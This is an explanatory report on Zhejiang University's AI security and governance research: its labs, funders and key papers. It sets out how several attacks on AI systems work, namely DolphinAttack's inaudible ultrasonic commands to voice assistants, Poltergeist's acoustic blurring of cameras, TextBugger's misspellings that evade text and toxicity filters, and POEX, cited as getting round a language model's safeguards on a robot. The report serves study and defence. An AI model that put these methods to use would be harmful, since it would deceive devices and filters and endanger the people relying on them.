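# Zhejiang University's research on AI security and AI governance

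## Which parts of Zhejiang University work on AI security and governance, and who backs them?

Zhejiang University is a public research university in Hangzhou, the eastern Chinese city where the technology company Alibaba is based. It is one of the country's main centres for computer science and engineering. Several of its laboratories attack AI systems to find weaknesses, build tools to test or correct those systems, and help write the technical standards that Chinese AI companies follow. Members of its law school and some of its engineers work on AI law and ethics.

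The Chinese word for the main subject here, *anquan* (安全), means both safety (preventing accidents and harmful output) and security (protection against attackers). Translators have to pick one each time. In *Full Translation*, their English version of China's 2017 national AI plan, Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) write "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in one passage and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" in another. The Chinese original, from 国务院 (2017), the State Council or cabinet, uses *anquan* both times. Specialists sometimes separate the two senses. In *全球人工智能标准发展报告*, a World Internet Conference report on AI standards, 呼, 杨 and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "self-protecting" *anquan* from a "harmless" one, and gloss them in English as Security and Safety respectively.

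At Zhejiang University, AI *anquan* is a broad term that covers both tricking voice assistants and detecting faked video, and the people doing this work are often in the same department. In its own news for 2024, one laboratory reported a national grant to a doctoral student for work on large models under attack and a national prize to a team that used large models to spot "risky content". An English-speaking university might well class the second project as content moderation.

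The main groups are these:

- The School of Cyber Science and Technology does much of the security research. The university opened a research centre for the field in 2017 and the school in 2019, and Ren Kui built up both.
- The State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security ("the key laboratory") is a nationally designated laboratory that shares many of the school's staff. It has a partner institute in Hangzhou's Binjiang district.
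- USSLab, under Xu Wenyuan, studies the security of sensors, devices and the systems that rely on them. Its best-known result is DolphinAttack, which gave voice assistants commands in ultrasound that people cannot hear.
- The Institute of Artificial Intelligence works on AI itself. Pan Yunhe and Wu Fei both gave it as their address in 吴, 阳 and colleagues (2018), in *人工智能的回顾与展望*, a review of the field.
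- Guanghua Law School is the university's law faculty and the base for its work on AI law.

Ji Shouling leads a further group, in the College of Computer Science and Technology, that studies attacks on AI models.

### Ren Kui's school

Ren came to Hangzhou from the State University of New York at Buffalo, where he held a named chair and directed a security and privacy laboratory. His colleagues Qin Zhan, now the school's deputy dean, and Ba Zhongjie, who works on deepfakes, earned their doctorates there. *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, a staff profile from about 2025 by 浙江大学网络空间安全研究中心, gives the fullest account of their work. It divides the research into four areas: data security and privacy, software and hardware security, AI security, and network and communications security.

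Of the 35 people in the profile's table, eight list AI security by name. Others list parts of it, such as AI-generated content or the hardware that large models run on. Yang Ziqi studies the privacy of training data and adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to make a model err. Chu Zhixuan, who worked on large models at Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant Group before joining, studies how to make such models trustworthy and explainable. Most of the people listed are security researchers, and the threats they describe usually come from human attackers. None of the biographies mentions AI systems that pursue goals of their own or resist correction, the worry behind much AI safety research in Britain and the United States.

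The school counts more than 410 papers in venues that the China Computer Federation puts in its top class, over 110 patents, contributions to 30 standards and more than 80 national, ministerial or provincial projects. These totals cover all of the school's work, including cryptography and chip design, so they are a poor measure of how much AI work it does. Staff are 37 years old on average, and over 80 percent have doctorates from abroad. In a profile from about 2023, the school (浙江大学网络空间安全学院) counted just over 40 staff, 110 doctoral students and 139 master's students.

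The 2023 profile ranks the university first in the world on CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their papers at selected conferences, and the 2025 profile ranks it second. Both rankings combine computer security with mobile computing over three years. An edition of the profile from about 2022, which counted only security, placed Zhejiang in a tie with Tsinghua University for seventh. The school grew in between, so part of the rise may be real, but part probably comes from adding mobile computing.

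Outside documents confirm Ren's standing. *新一代人工智能白皮书（2020年）*, an industry white paper on AI (李, 田 and colleagues, 2021), lists him on its expert committee as dean of the school. By 2024, speaker biographies from the security conference Black Hat listed him as dean of the whole College of Computer Science and Technology and executive deputy director of the key laboratory. The school says he also sits on the national committee for data standards and on an expert committee that advises on national data policy.

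The 2025 profile lists Chinese and American funders for Ren, whose career spans both countries. The Chinese funders include the science ministry, the National Natural Science Foundation, the province, Huawei, Alibaba and Ant. The American ones include the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and Amazon. At least two colleagues, Lin Feng and Zhang Fan, list defence projects. Two of the school's research bases work on governance. One, under the Cyberspace Administration of China and the education ministry, studies the international governance of cyberspace. The other, under the industry ministry, works on standards for information security and privacy.

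### The key laboratory and its district

Many of the same people also work in the key laboratory, which has national status. In about 2022 Ren was directing a provincial laboratory for "blockchain and cyberspace governance", and the school was preparing a bid for a national one. The national laboratory was operating by August 2023. Its director is Chen Chun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and one of his deputies is Chen Gang, a vice-president of the university. According to the laboratory's own news page, 区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室, the network engineer Wu Jianping chairs its academic committee, and the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum took part in the committee's November 2024 meeting.

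Blockchain comes first in the laboratory's name and takes up much of its daily work. The laboratory came to AI largely through questions about data. Yang Xiaohu, another deputy director, argued at a blockchain conference in September 2023 that people cannot trust a model or its answers if nobody can vouch for its training data. He expected addressing this problem to become the biggest use for blockchain. Blockchain is better suited to detecting tampering than to ensuring accuracy, because a shared ledger can show that a file has not changed since someone registered it, but not that its contents were true to begin with.

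The local government is the most visible partner. The Binjiang institute describes itself as a joint venture of the university, the district government and the Hangzhou high-tech zone, and as the only base that the key laboratory shares with a local government (杭州高新区(滨江)区块链与数据安全研究院, 2024). It registered in May 2023 and had nearly 150 research and development staff a year later. Its four centres cover blockchain, data security, data intelligence and Web3 (online services built on blockchains). In July 2024, Ren presided over a meeting where the institute's management committee approved the budget with the district's party secretary present. The secretary's speech focused on local industry, and an institute with this backing has good reason to develop products as well as publish papers.

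By then, AI security was one of those products. In August 2024 the institute announced that Hangzhou's city research programme had accepted Ren's project on testing large models. The project is meant to check a model's training data, the software framework it runs on and the content it generates, with trials in finance. It builds on AIcert, an AI testing platform the institute had already released. The institute says AIcert's users include China Southern Power Grid and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao.

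### Pan Yunhe and "AI 2.0"

National funding for this work follows an agenda that Pan Yunhe, a computer science professor at Zhejiang, helped set. Pan was president of the university from 1995 to 2006 and later a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), he argued that AI had suffered three setbacks in sixty years because each time it did not fit the "information environment" around it. The first was a damning British report in 1973. The second was Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had spent $850 million by 1992 without a breakthrough. The third was Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense by hand, which lost out to search engines and big data. Pan's explanation fits Cyc best and the 1973 setback rather poorly, since he says AI was then in its infancy.

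By 2016, in Pan's view, four things had changed:

- Phones, sensors and wearable devices had added a "cyber" space to the older pair of physical world and human society.
- Demand for AI now came from cities, hospitals and factories more than from academic curiosity.
- The goal had moved from imitating a human mind to building systems that combine people, machines and networks.
- Data had become abundant and mixed, with text, video and sensor readings side by side.

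From this Pan drew five directions for Chinese research. Big-data intelligence would turn data into knowledge and knowledge into action. Internet crowd intelligence would organise large numbers of people online, as Wikipedia does. Cross-media intelligence would learn from text, images and sound together. Human-machine hybrid intelligence would combine human and computer abilities, as in surgery they perform together. Autonomous systems meant driverless vehicles and intelligent factories, which he thought more promising than robots built to look like animals.

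Pan said little about safety. He noted that deep-learning models are hard to explain and wanted models that are easier to explain. He mentioned famous scientists' warnings about the end of the human race only as evidence of public excitement. He also thought machines were unlikely to overtake people in general intelligence within sixty years, a forecast that looks far too slow ten years later.

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's target areas for progress by 2020 are Pan's five, although the English version uses "swarm" instead of "crowd". The phrasing is also similar. Pan wrote of going from data to knowledge and then to intelligent behaviour, and the plan describes going from data to knowledge and then to decisions. Pan's ideas reached the plan through the Academy, where he led a study of AI strategy. Engineers from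 across the country contributed to that study, so the university can claim a leading part in the plan's research agenda but can hardly claim authorship of the whole plan.

The plan goes well beyond Pan's paper on risk. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, it warns of changes in employment, violations of privacy and trouble for law and international relations. It calls for China to have its first ethical norms in some areas by 2020, initial AI laws and regulations by 2025, along with the capacity to assess and control AI *anquan*, and fuller laws and norms by 2030. The 2025 target matters most for Hangzhou because it created official demand for the kind of testing tools that Ren's group builds.

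In November 2017 the science ministry formed a 27-member committee, chaired by Pan, to advise on AI plans and projects. Most members were academics and five came from industry, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Three years later, in its call for AI projects, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the ministry offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks under the same five directions. Each project on shared technologies or applications had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state, which gives a university good reason to bring in a company.

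This programme funded some security research by Ren's colleagues, although it grew out of Pan's paper, which contained little about security. Wang Zhibo, who works on AI security, leads part of one of the programme's projects. According to the 2022 profile, the school took on the science ministry's first major research project on AI security.

The university also runs an English-language journal with the Academy, *Frontiers of Information Technology and Electronic Engineering*, which devoted its first issue of 2017 to AI 2.0, half a year before the plan appeared. Pan wrote the introduction. The eleven papers included surveys of four of his five directions, and Wu Fei and Chen Chun, the key laboratory's present director, helped write the one on big data. The other papers covered topics such as manufacturing and robotic cars, and no title mentioned safety or ethics. The Academy's journal *Engineering*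 later covered ethics in a special issue on rethinking AI, which also included a new paper by Pan.

### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) is a research institute in Hangzhou, separate from the university. The provincial government, the university and Alibaba founded it together in 2017. The lab is mistaken for part of the university mostly in English, because its Chinese name refers to a river, not the province. Some people have ties to both, and 李 and colleagues list Pan as the lab's chief scientist for AI.

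The lab has since shifted towards computing for the sciences, and its clearest work on AI governance concerns GeoGPT, a non-profit platform of large models for the earth sciences that is open to users worldwide. 呼 and colleagues describe an international committee that oversees the platform, with members from geoscience, AI, data governance, law and ethics. The lab also based a risk assessment for the platform on existing rules, including ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI in an organisation), the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST.

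This is an unusually broad set of references for a scientific model, and it means a Chinese state-backed lab is measuring itself against Western rules as well as Chinese ones. But the account appears in an appendix of good examples, in a report that four of the lab's staff contributed to, and the account describes no case in which the committee stopped or changed anything. The staff's contribution also suggests that the lab is one of the organisations that help shape Chinese views on AI standards.

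### Alibaba, Ant and the Hangzhou start-ups

Alibaba has ties to the university beyond its part in Zhejiang Lab. The 2022 profile lists a joint laboratory with Alibaba for cyberspace security and another with Ant Group for data security and privacy, which is part of a wider centre for financial technology. It also lists similar ventures with Huawei and a provincial media group, but gives no dates or budgets for any of them.

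Some results are specific enough to count as joint research. Qin Zhan's methods went into Datatrust, Alibaba's data security platform, and Zhao Yongwang worked on a security framework for Ant's distributed financial system. In February 2024 a national testing centre for financial technology led the Binjiang institute, Ant and others in completing a standard that grades privacy-preserving computation products on five levels of security. These products let several parties use data without revealing it. Nearly all of this work protects data, and Taobao's use of AIcert comes closest to testing AI models. The companies are both sponsors and customers, so a published finding against one of their systems would be better evidence of the university's independence than another deployment.

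DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose open models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has a much weaker connection to Zhejiang University. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, earned his bachelor's and master's degrees there in electronic and communication engineering, but this is not evidence that the university's laboratories or security researchers helped develop DeepSeek's models.

The Chinese press calls a group of young Hangzhou technology firms the "six little dragons". Three of them have founders from Zhejiang University: DeepSeek, the robot maker DEEP Robotics, and Manycore Tech, which makes software for three-dimensional interior design. Wang Xingxing, who founded the rival robot maker Unitree, studied at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, a different institution. The lead founders of the games studio Game Science and the brain-interface company BrainCo studied elsewhere. Of the three firms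 with Zhejiang University founders, DEEP Robotics has the clearest research tie to the university, because its founder Zhu Qiuguo teaches there and developed four-legged robots there. That research is about how robots walk, not AI security.

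## What have its security laboratories shown about attacks on AI systems?

### Commands that people cannot hear

USSLab's ultrasonic attack on voice assistants exploits a hardware weakness. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) traced it to the microphone and its circuitry, which handle sound before any speech recognition software does. Phones and smart speakers filter out sound above 20 kHz, roughly the limit of human hearing, but only after the microphone has altered the signal.

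An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to its input. A real one adds a small term in the square of the input, so an input s gives an output As + Bs². Suppose an attacker uses a spoken command, m(t), to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f. The sound in the air is then

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

All of its energy lies near f, so people hear nothing, and the filter removes the As part of the output. The squared part behaves differently. Since cos²(x) = ½ + ½cos(2x),

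s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² cos(4πft)

The filter also removes the second half of this, which lies near 2f. The first half expands to ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)². The m(t) term is the original command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The constant ½ makes no sound, and ½m(t)² is distortion.

For example, suppose the command is a 1 kHz tone and the carrier is 25 kHz. The sound in the air has components at 24, 25 and 26 kHz. Squaring creates new components at the differences between these frequencies, which are 1 kHz (25 − 24 and 26 − 25) and 2 kHz (26 − 24). At full modulation the 2 kHz distortion has only a quarter of the amplitude of the 1 kHz tone, but real devices can distort the command more. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, they measured unwanted tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz. A square term can't produce the one at 1,200 Hz, so the formula is only an approximation.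 At some carrier frequencies the unwanted tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and speech became too distorted to recognise.

The team tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. Inaudible commands started a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. Every device accepted them except the iPhone 6 Plus, which responded to the wake phrase from 2 cm away but not to the command that followed.

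The attack's main limit was its range, which made it practical mainly against nearby devices. It worked from 175 cm on an iPhone 4s and 165 cm on an Amazon Echo, but only 10 cm in the Audi. The laboratory speaker produced 125 decibels at 10 cm, and a portable version built around a phone had a range of 27 cm. Noise also limited the attack. An Apple Watch carried out the command "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise in the background, but only 30 percent of the time with street noise. Siri also checks whether the wake phrase matches the device owner's voice, although 35 of 89 synthetic voices passed that check.

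Zhang and colleagues proposed microphones that suppress ultrasound, circuits that detect and cancel a hidden command, and software that recognises the distortion the command leaves. Their software classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but every recording was of the phrase "Hey Siri", and 14 is far too few to estimate an error rate. A later detector, EarArray, relies on the fact that ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound. It caught 99 percent of inaudible commands, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

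### Sound against cameras

In DolphinAttack, the speech recogniser transcribed the command correctly. Much of the research on attacking AI instead concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model itself err. The attacker usually edits the pixels of a picture. USSLab looked for ways to produce the same kind of error through a camera's hardware.

In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) attacked the camera's image stabiliser. (The first author is Ji Xiaoyu of USSLab, not Ji Shouling.) A stabiliser relies on motion sensors, which contain a small mass that shifts when the camera moves. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency can shake it while the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture.

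The team calculated how much blur a false reading would cause. If the sensor reports a sideways acceleration a during an exposure of length T, the stabiliser compensates for a displacement of ½aT². The lens scales this displacement by f/u, its focal length divided by the distance to the object, so the streak is faT²/2u long. Doubling the exposure time makes the streak four times as long. A false rotation produces a circular blur, and a false movement towards the scene produces a radial one.

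Certain kinds of blur can make an object detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel it. In preliminary tests with ordinary photo-editing filters, the detector YOLO V3 found a car with 99.7 percent confidence in a sharp image but found nothing after moderate horizontal blur. Slight blur made it report a person with 90 percent confidence in an empty part of another image, and rotational blur made it label a car as a person with 97 percent confidence. The attack has a version for each type of error. To find an effective blur, the attacker needs only the detector's outputs and confidence scores, plus a camera of the same model as the target's to study.

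Ji and colleagues report that the Poltergeist attacks worked on four academic detectors and on the one in Apollo, a commercial self-driving system. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make popular detectors fail nearly 100 percent of the time. That figure is more plausible for hiding an object than for making a detector report a chosen one, which is harder. The attacks require a speaker at the roadside, on the vehicle or already inside it, and an attacker who knows the camera.

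In the 2026 study, led from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues tried a simpler attack with low-frequency sound. They used a webcam without a stabiliser, 100 test images on a monitor and the newer detector YOLO11. Around two resonant frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 percent. They argue that low frequencies would work from further away, but they bolted the webcam to the speaker, so the experiment didn't test range. The result supports the idea that vibration can cause errors in a current detector. It does not replicate Poltergeist, because the webcam had no stabiliser to attack and the researchers didn't choose the blur to produce a particular error.

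### Misspelled words and text filters

Ji Shouling's group applied adversarial examples to text, where small changes are harder to hide than in images. Readers notice a changed word more easily than a slightly darker pixel, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tried to change the label a classifier gives a passage while keeping its meaning clear to people. They presented the work at a security conference in early 2019.

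TextBugger starts by finding the words that matter most. With full access to the model, it calculates how strongly the model's confidence responds to each word. With access only to the answers, it scores each sentence separately, on the theory that most sentences in a review state facts and a few carry the opinion. Within the important sentences, it removes one word at a time and records the change in confidence:

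importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

TextBugger then alters words, starting with the most important. Four of its five kinds of edit change characters by adding a space, dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, or substituting a character that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the word with one of similar meaning. For each word, TextBugger tries all five and keeps the edit that most lowers the model's confidence. The attack ends when the label changes, and fails if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original text falls below a set threshold.

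The character edits worked because classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. A person reads "terrib1e" as "terrible", but such a model loses the strongest evidence in the review. Substituting synonyms needed more care because some word representations then in use placed "worst" and "better" close together, since they appear in similar sentences. A careless substitution would have reversed the review's meaning.

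TextBugger succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's text analysis services on film reviews. Against Amazon's, it took 4.61 seconds, and the altered reviews stayed 97 percent similar in meaning to the originals by the automatic measure. In one example, edits to a few words changed Amazon's rating of a hostile review from 100 percent negative to 89 percent positive. On another text, the rating given by Perspective, a service for detecting abusive comments, went from 92 percent toxic to 78 percent non-toxic. Human readers still classified 94.9 percent of the altered texts correctly.

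This last figure matters most, because an attack that also confuses people is weak evidence of a flaw in the AI system. The perfect scores are less informative than they look, because they came from film reviews, which give an attacker many more words to choose from than short comments do. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which said they would fix it in their next versions.

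### DeepSec and Carlini's critique

By 2019 researchers had published dozens of attacks and defences, but had usually tested them in different ways. To compare them more consistently, Ji Shouling's group built DeepSec, a platform that re-implemented 16 attacks and 13 defences. Ling, Ji and colleagues presented it at a leading security conference that year, with comparisons on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures).

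The paper's basic measure for an attack was the misclassification rate, the share of altered images that the model labelled wrongly. For defences meant to keep the model's answers correct, the paper averaged the results over many attacks. For defences that only flag suspicious images, it used AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. It concluded that the defences were all "more or less" effective.

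Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, called DeepSec's results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019). He had broken several published defences. He also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DeepSec appeared.

Carlini's main objection was that DeepSec built adversarial examples against an undefended model and replayed them against the defended ones, rather than attacking the defences directly. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a thread on DeepSec's GitHub page, he compared this to designing a computer that stores its bytes in an odd order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only until someone rewrote the malware.

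A DeepSec author replied that the paper stated at the outset that its attackers would not know about the defences. He added that attacks tailored to a defence depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best possible. That is true, but Carlini's objection still holds, because if a better attack may exist, a test can only show an upper limit on how robust a defence is. This is a reason to try harder attacks, not to call a defence effective after an easy one. Carlini accepted that the experiment showed something about whether attacks transfer from one model to another, and asked the authors to limit their conclusions to that.

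A related problem is that DeepSec averaged its results across attacks. A defence that stops nine attacks and always fails against a tenth scores 90 percent on average, but a real attacker would use the tenth. The averages also combined attacks with different rules about how much of an image they may change. Nothing in the GitHub exchanges answers this objection, which seems hard to rebut.

Carlini also found that DeepSec's versions of well-known attacks were too weak:

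| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 76% | 95% | The official code |
| BIM (many small steps) | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier research |
| PGD (many small steps) | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier research |

The FGSM comparison is the strongest of these because it used the same model. Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times and got a mean of 32.7 percent with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between that result and 66 percent. DeepSec gave no error bars, and this much variation makes many of the smaller differences it reported between attacks meaningless.

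DeepSec's success rates put two related attacks in the wrong order against one defence because the rates were calculated on different sets of images. The paper reported 39 percent for LLC, counting only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, and 16.3 percent for the stronger attack, ILLC, counting all 1,000 images. LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

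DeepSec's training of the defended models was easier to justify. PGD adversarial training, the strongest defence of the time, repeatedly attacks a model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. DeepSec used a smaller network than the inventors of PGD training recommended, trained it for 20 rounds instead of 83, and mixed in unaltered images. In the thread *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the DeepSec author admitted that the group had "carelessly mixed" the images and promised a fix. He defended the smaller network and shorter training because giving every defence the same network and training time seemed to him the fairest comparison.

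Aleksander Mądry, one of the method's inventors, joined the thread and largely agreed with Carlini. He accepted that comparing methods with a fixed network and training time could be fair if each method's other settings were tuned to suit. DeepSec's set-up could therefore have been used to study a narrow question about small networks, but it could not support the conclusion that a weaker form of adversarial training was better in general.

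Their dispute over how much attackers could change an image was more evenly balanced than the critique suggests. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, DeepSec let attackers change every CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. In *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019), a DeepSec author pointed to an influential 2015 paper that had used 0.1. Carlini replied that the passage wasn't testing defences, but the choice did have a precedent. DeepSec also tried limits as high as 0.6, which can't be justified as a test of robustness, because a limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey, leaving no right answer to defend. The DeepSec author said these higher limits were only for a side test of how detection varied with the size of the change.

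So the central objections hold, and DeepSec's ranking of defences is unreliable. The ranking could have misled others, because by March 2019 a speaker at another conference had quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences worked. The project also seems to have stalled. Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, a record of the code's public history, lists the last change on 21 May 2019 and 15 reported issues still open years later.

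### Language models, agents and robots

Carlini's argument applies to language models with little change. Companies often protect a chatbot with a filter that blocks harmful requests. If they test the filter on requests written to get past an unprotected chatbot, they repeat DeepSec's mistake. The test measures how well the filter stops attackers who don't know it exists, but anyone can discover the filter by using the product for an afternoon.

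TextBugger's trick of misspelling words so that a model treats them as unknown is much less effective against current language models, which split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces and can usually work out a misspelling from its context. Its search method has held up better. It needs only a system that returns a score and allows repeated attempts, as many of the smaller classifiers that screen text for large models do.

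DolphinAttack has probably become more important because assistants can do more. In 2017 a hidden command could place a call or open a website. An agent built on a language model may be able to send money, write to colleagues or run software. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps little, since an owner might reasonably ask it to "open the back door". The more useful protections are better microphones and a confirmation step before any action that is hard to undo.

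Robots are exposed to both kinds of attack because the same system takes in sensor data, interprets instructions and moves. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites work by USSLab's Xu Wenyuan and Yan Chen alongside attacks on the models that now control robots. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists the attacks POEX (2024), which gets past a language model's safeguards and produces a plan that a robot can carry out, and FreezeVLA (2025), which uses altered images to stop a robot from acting.

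The survey records only simulated tests for both, so they show that the models are vulnerable but not how often an attack would succeed on a real machine. DolphinAttack's results suggest that simulated and real results could differ greatly. Its range varied by more than a factor of twenty between two generations of iPhone running the same assistant, mostly because of their audio hardware.

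## What methods has it built to correct, test and safeguard AI models?

### Knowledge editing

Retraining a large language model to fix one wrong fact is expensive and can introduce new errors. Knowledge editing aims to change only that fact. Zhang Ningyu and Chen Huajun's group at Zhejiang has worked on knowledge editing for several years and maintains EasyEdit, a widely used toolkit.

Let f be the original model, and suppose someone wants it to answer the question q with a. The edit has a scope, S(q), which contains q and every other way of asking the same thing. The edited model f′ should then satisfy

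f′(x) = a, if x is in S(q)

f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

The difficulty is that nobody can list everything in S(q), so the method has to work out the boundary from one or two examples. Researchers usually check the result with four measures. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, use an edit about the husband of Grete Stern, which can illustrate all four:

- Reliability is whether the model now answers "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola".
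- Generalisation is whether it gives the same answer to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Locality is whether unrelated answers stay the same, such as the date of a clock tower in London.
- Portability is whether the model can reason from the new fact, for example to say where Stern's husband was born.

The clock tower question is an easy test of locality. A question about Stern's birthplace would be harder, because an imprecise edit is more likely to corrupt the model's answers about her than its answers about London.

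*EasyEdit* (2023) presents the toolkit as a single framework for many editing methods and language models, which lets researchers compare methods without rewriting each one. The methods fall into four families. Fine-tuning methods train the model further on the new fact while limiting how much it can change. Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict how to change the model. Locate-then-edit methods find the parts of the model that carry a fact and change only those. Extension methods leave the original parameters unchanged and add new ones, such as a separate memory for edited facts. EasyEdit2 (2025) added steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, without permanently changing its parameters.

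Papers on these methods commonly reported success rates around 96 percent. Yang and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baidu, doubted that the methods would work as well in ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections and picked out the ones a model got wrong. They used EasyEdit to correct each error, then asked the question again in a realistic way. The average success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5 percent.

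The table gives their results for that model. The last two columns come from a harsher test on 1,000 questions, in which they made the edits one after another and checked the model at the end.

| Method | Family | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
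| MEND | Meta-learning | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | Locate-then-edit | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GRACE | Extension | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |
| WISE | Extension | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four features of the usual test. The question is worded exactly as it was in the edit. The test also feeds the model the correct answer word by word, so if the model starts with the wrong first name, the test still supplies "Horacio" and the model only has to predict the next word. The test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. And it gives partial credit to wrong answers that share a word with the right one.

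Much of the drop in measured success came from removing the cut-off on answers. On another model, Llama-3-8b, FT-M's success fell from 100 percent to 20.2 percent once the model could finish its answer naturally, with no other change to the test. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly answered "April 1st" and then contradicted itself. Some of these models failed to stop rather than to learn, since the one that repeated Röntgen's name had plainly absorbed the edit. That problem may be easier to fix than one would expect from the 20.2 percent score, but a user would still get a bad answer.

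The results after 1,000 edits are a more serious problem. On Llama-2, FT-M kept about half of its corrections but failed to preserve most of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but hardly corrected anything. Batching the edits didn't solve the problem, since no method that allowed it reached 30 percent on 1,000 edits. Anyone who maintains a real system would want to make thousands of corrections over its life, so editing, at least with these methods, isn't yet a substitute for retraining the model or giving it a document to consult.

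The study covers only three models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Yang and colleagues call it an existence proof rather than a full survey. It also suggests that EasyEdit is useful, since the critics could test six methods on equal terms because the toolkit already contained them. Zhang's group cites the critique in *CKnowEdit* (2024), its Chinese-language dataset of linguistic, factual and logical errors.

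The group has also applied editing to safety. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced SafeEdit, a test set for edits meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Here an edit's scope has to include disguised versions of a harmful request, and locality means that the model still helps with harmless ones. Yang and colleagues edited only facts, so their percentages don't apply to safety edits, but their point about cut-off answers does. A refusal is worthless if the model supplies the instructions later on, so a fair test has to cover the whole answer.

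### Stable learning

Editing suits a model that has one fact wrong, but a model that relies on the wrong clue may give right answers for years and then fail when conditions change. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Kuang Kun and Wu Fei work on stable learning, which tries to prevent this problem during training. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019) describes the goal as a model that predicts "uniformly well" on any data point, including data from settings missing from the training data.

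The main technique gives each training example a weight, chosen so that the features stop being correlated with one another. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs, and the animal's shape is what really makes it a wolf:

| Content of the photograph | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like shape, snow | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Wolf-like shape, no snow | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Other shape, snow | 10 | 5 | 50 |
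| Other shape, no snow | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |

A group's weight is the share of photographs it would have if shape and snow were independent, divided by its actual share. Half the photographs show the shape and half show snow, so under independence each group would have 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The first group has 45 percent, so its weight is 25/45, or about 0.56. The second has 5 percent, so its weight is 25/5, or 5.

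Before weighting, a model that relies only on snow is right on 180 of 200 photographs. Afterwards, its weighted accuracy is exactly 50%, no better than chance, while a model that relies on shape is still right every time. Training therefore stops rewarding the use of snow. The method is attractive because nobody has to identify snow as the misleading clue.

Stable learning draws on the study of cause and effect. If doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, a simple comparison makes the drug look harmful. *Mining Stable Preferences* (2023) describes earlier work in which Kuang and colleagues learned weights that make a treatment independent of confounding factors such as the severity of illness. Stable learning extends this to every feature, treating each in turn as the treatment.

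Weighting the photographs this way makes the data less informative. Twenty unusual photographs now carry half the total weight, so any oddity in them counts nine times as much as an oddity in the rest. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this loss. Here it is about 72, so the 200 weighted photographs are roughly as informative as 72 unweighted ones. If the split were 99, 1, 1 and 99, it would drop to about 8. If the collection had no photographs of wolves without snow, the method would have none to give more weight to.

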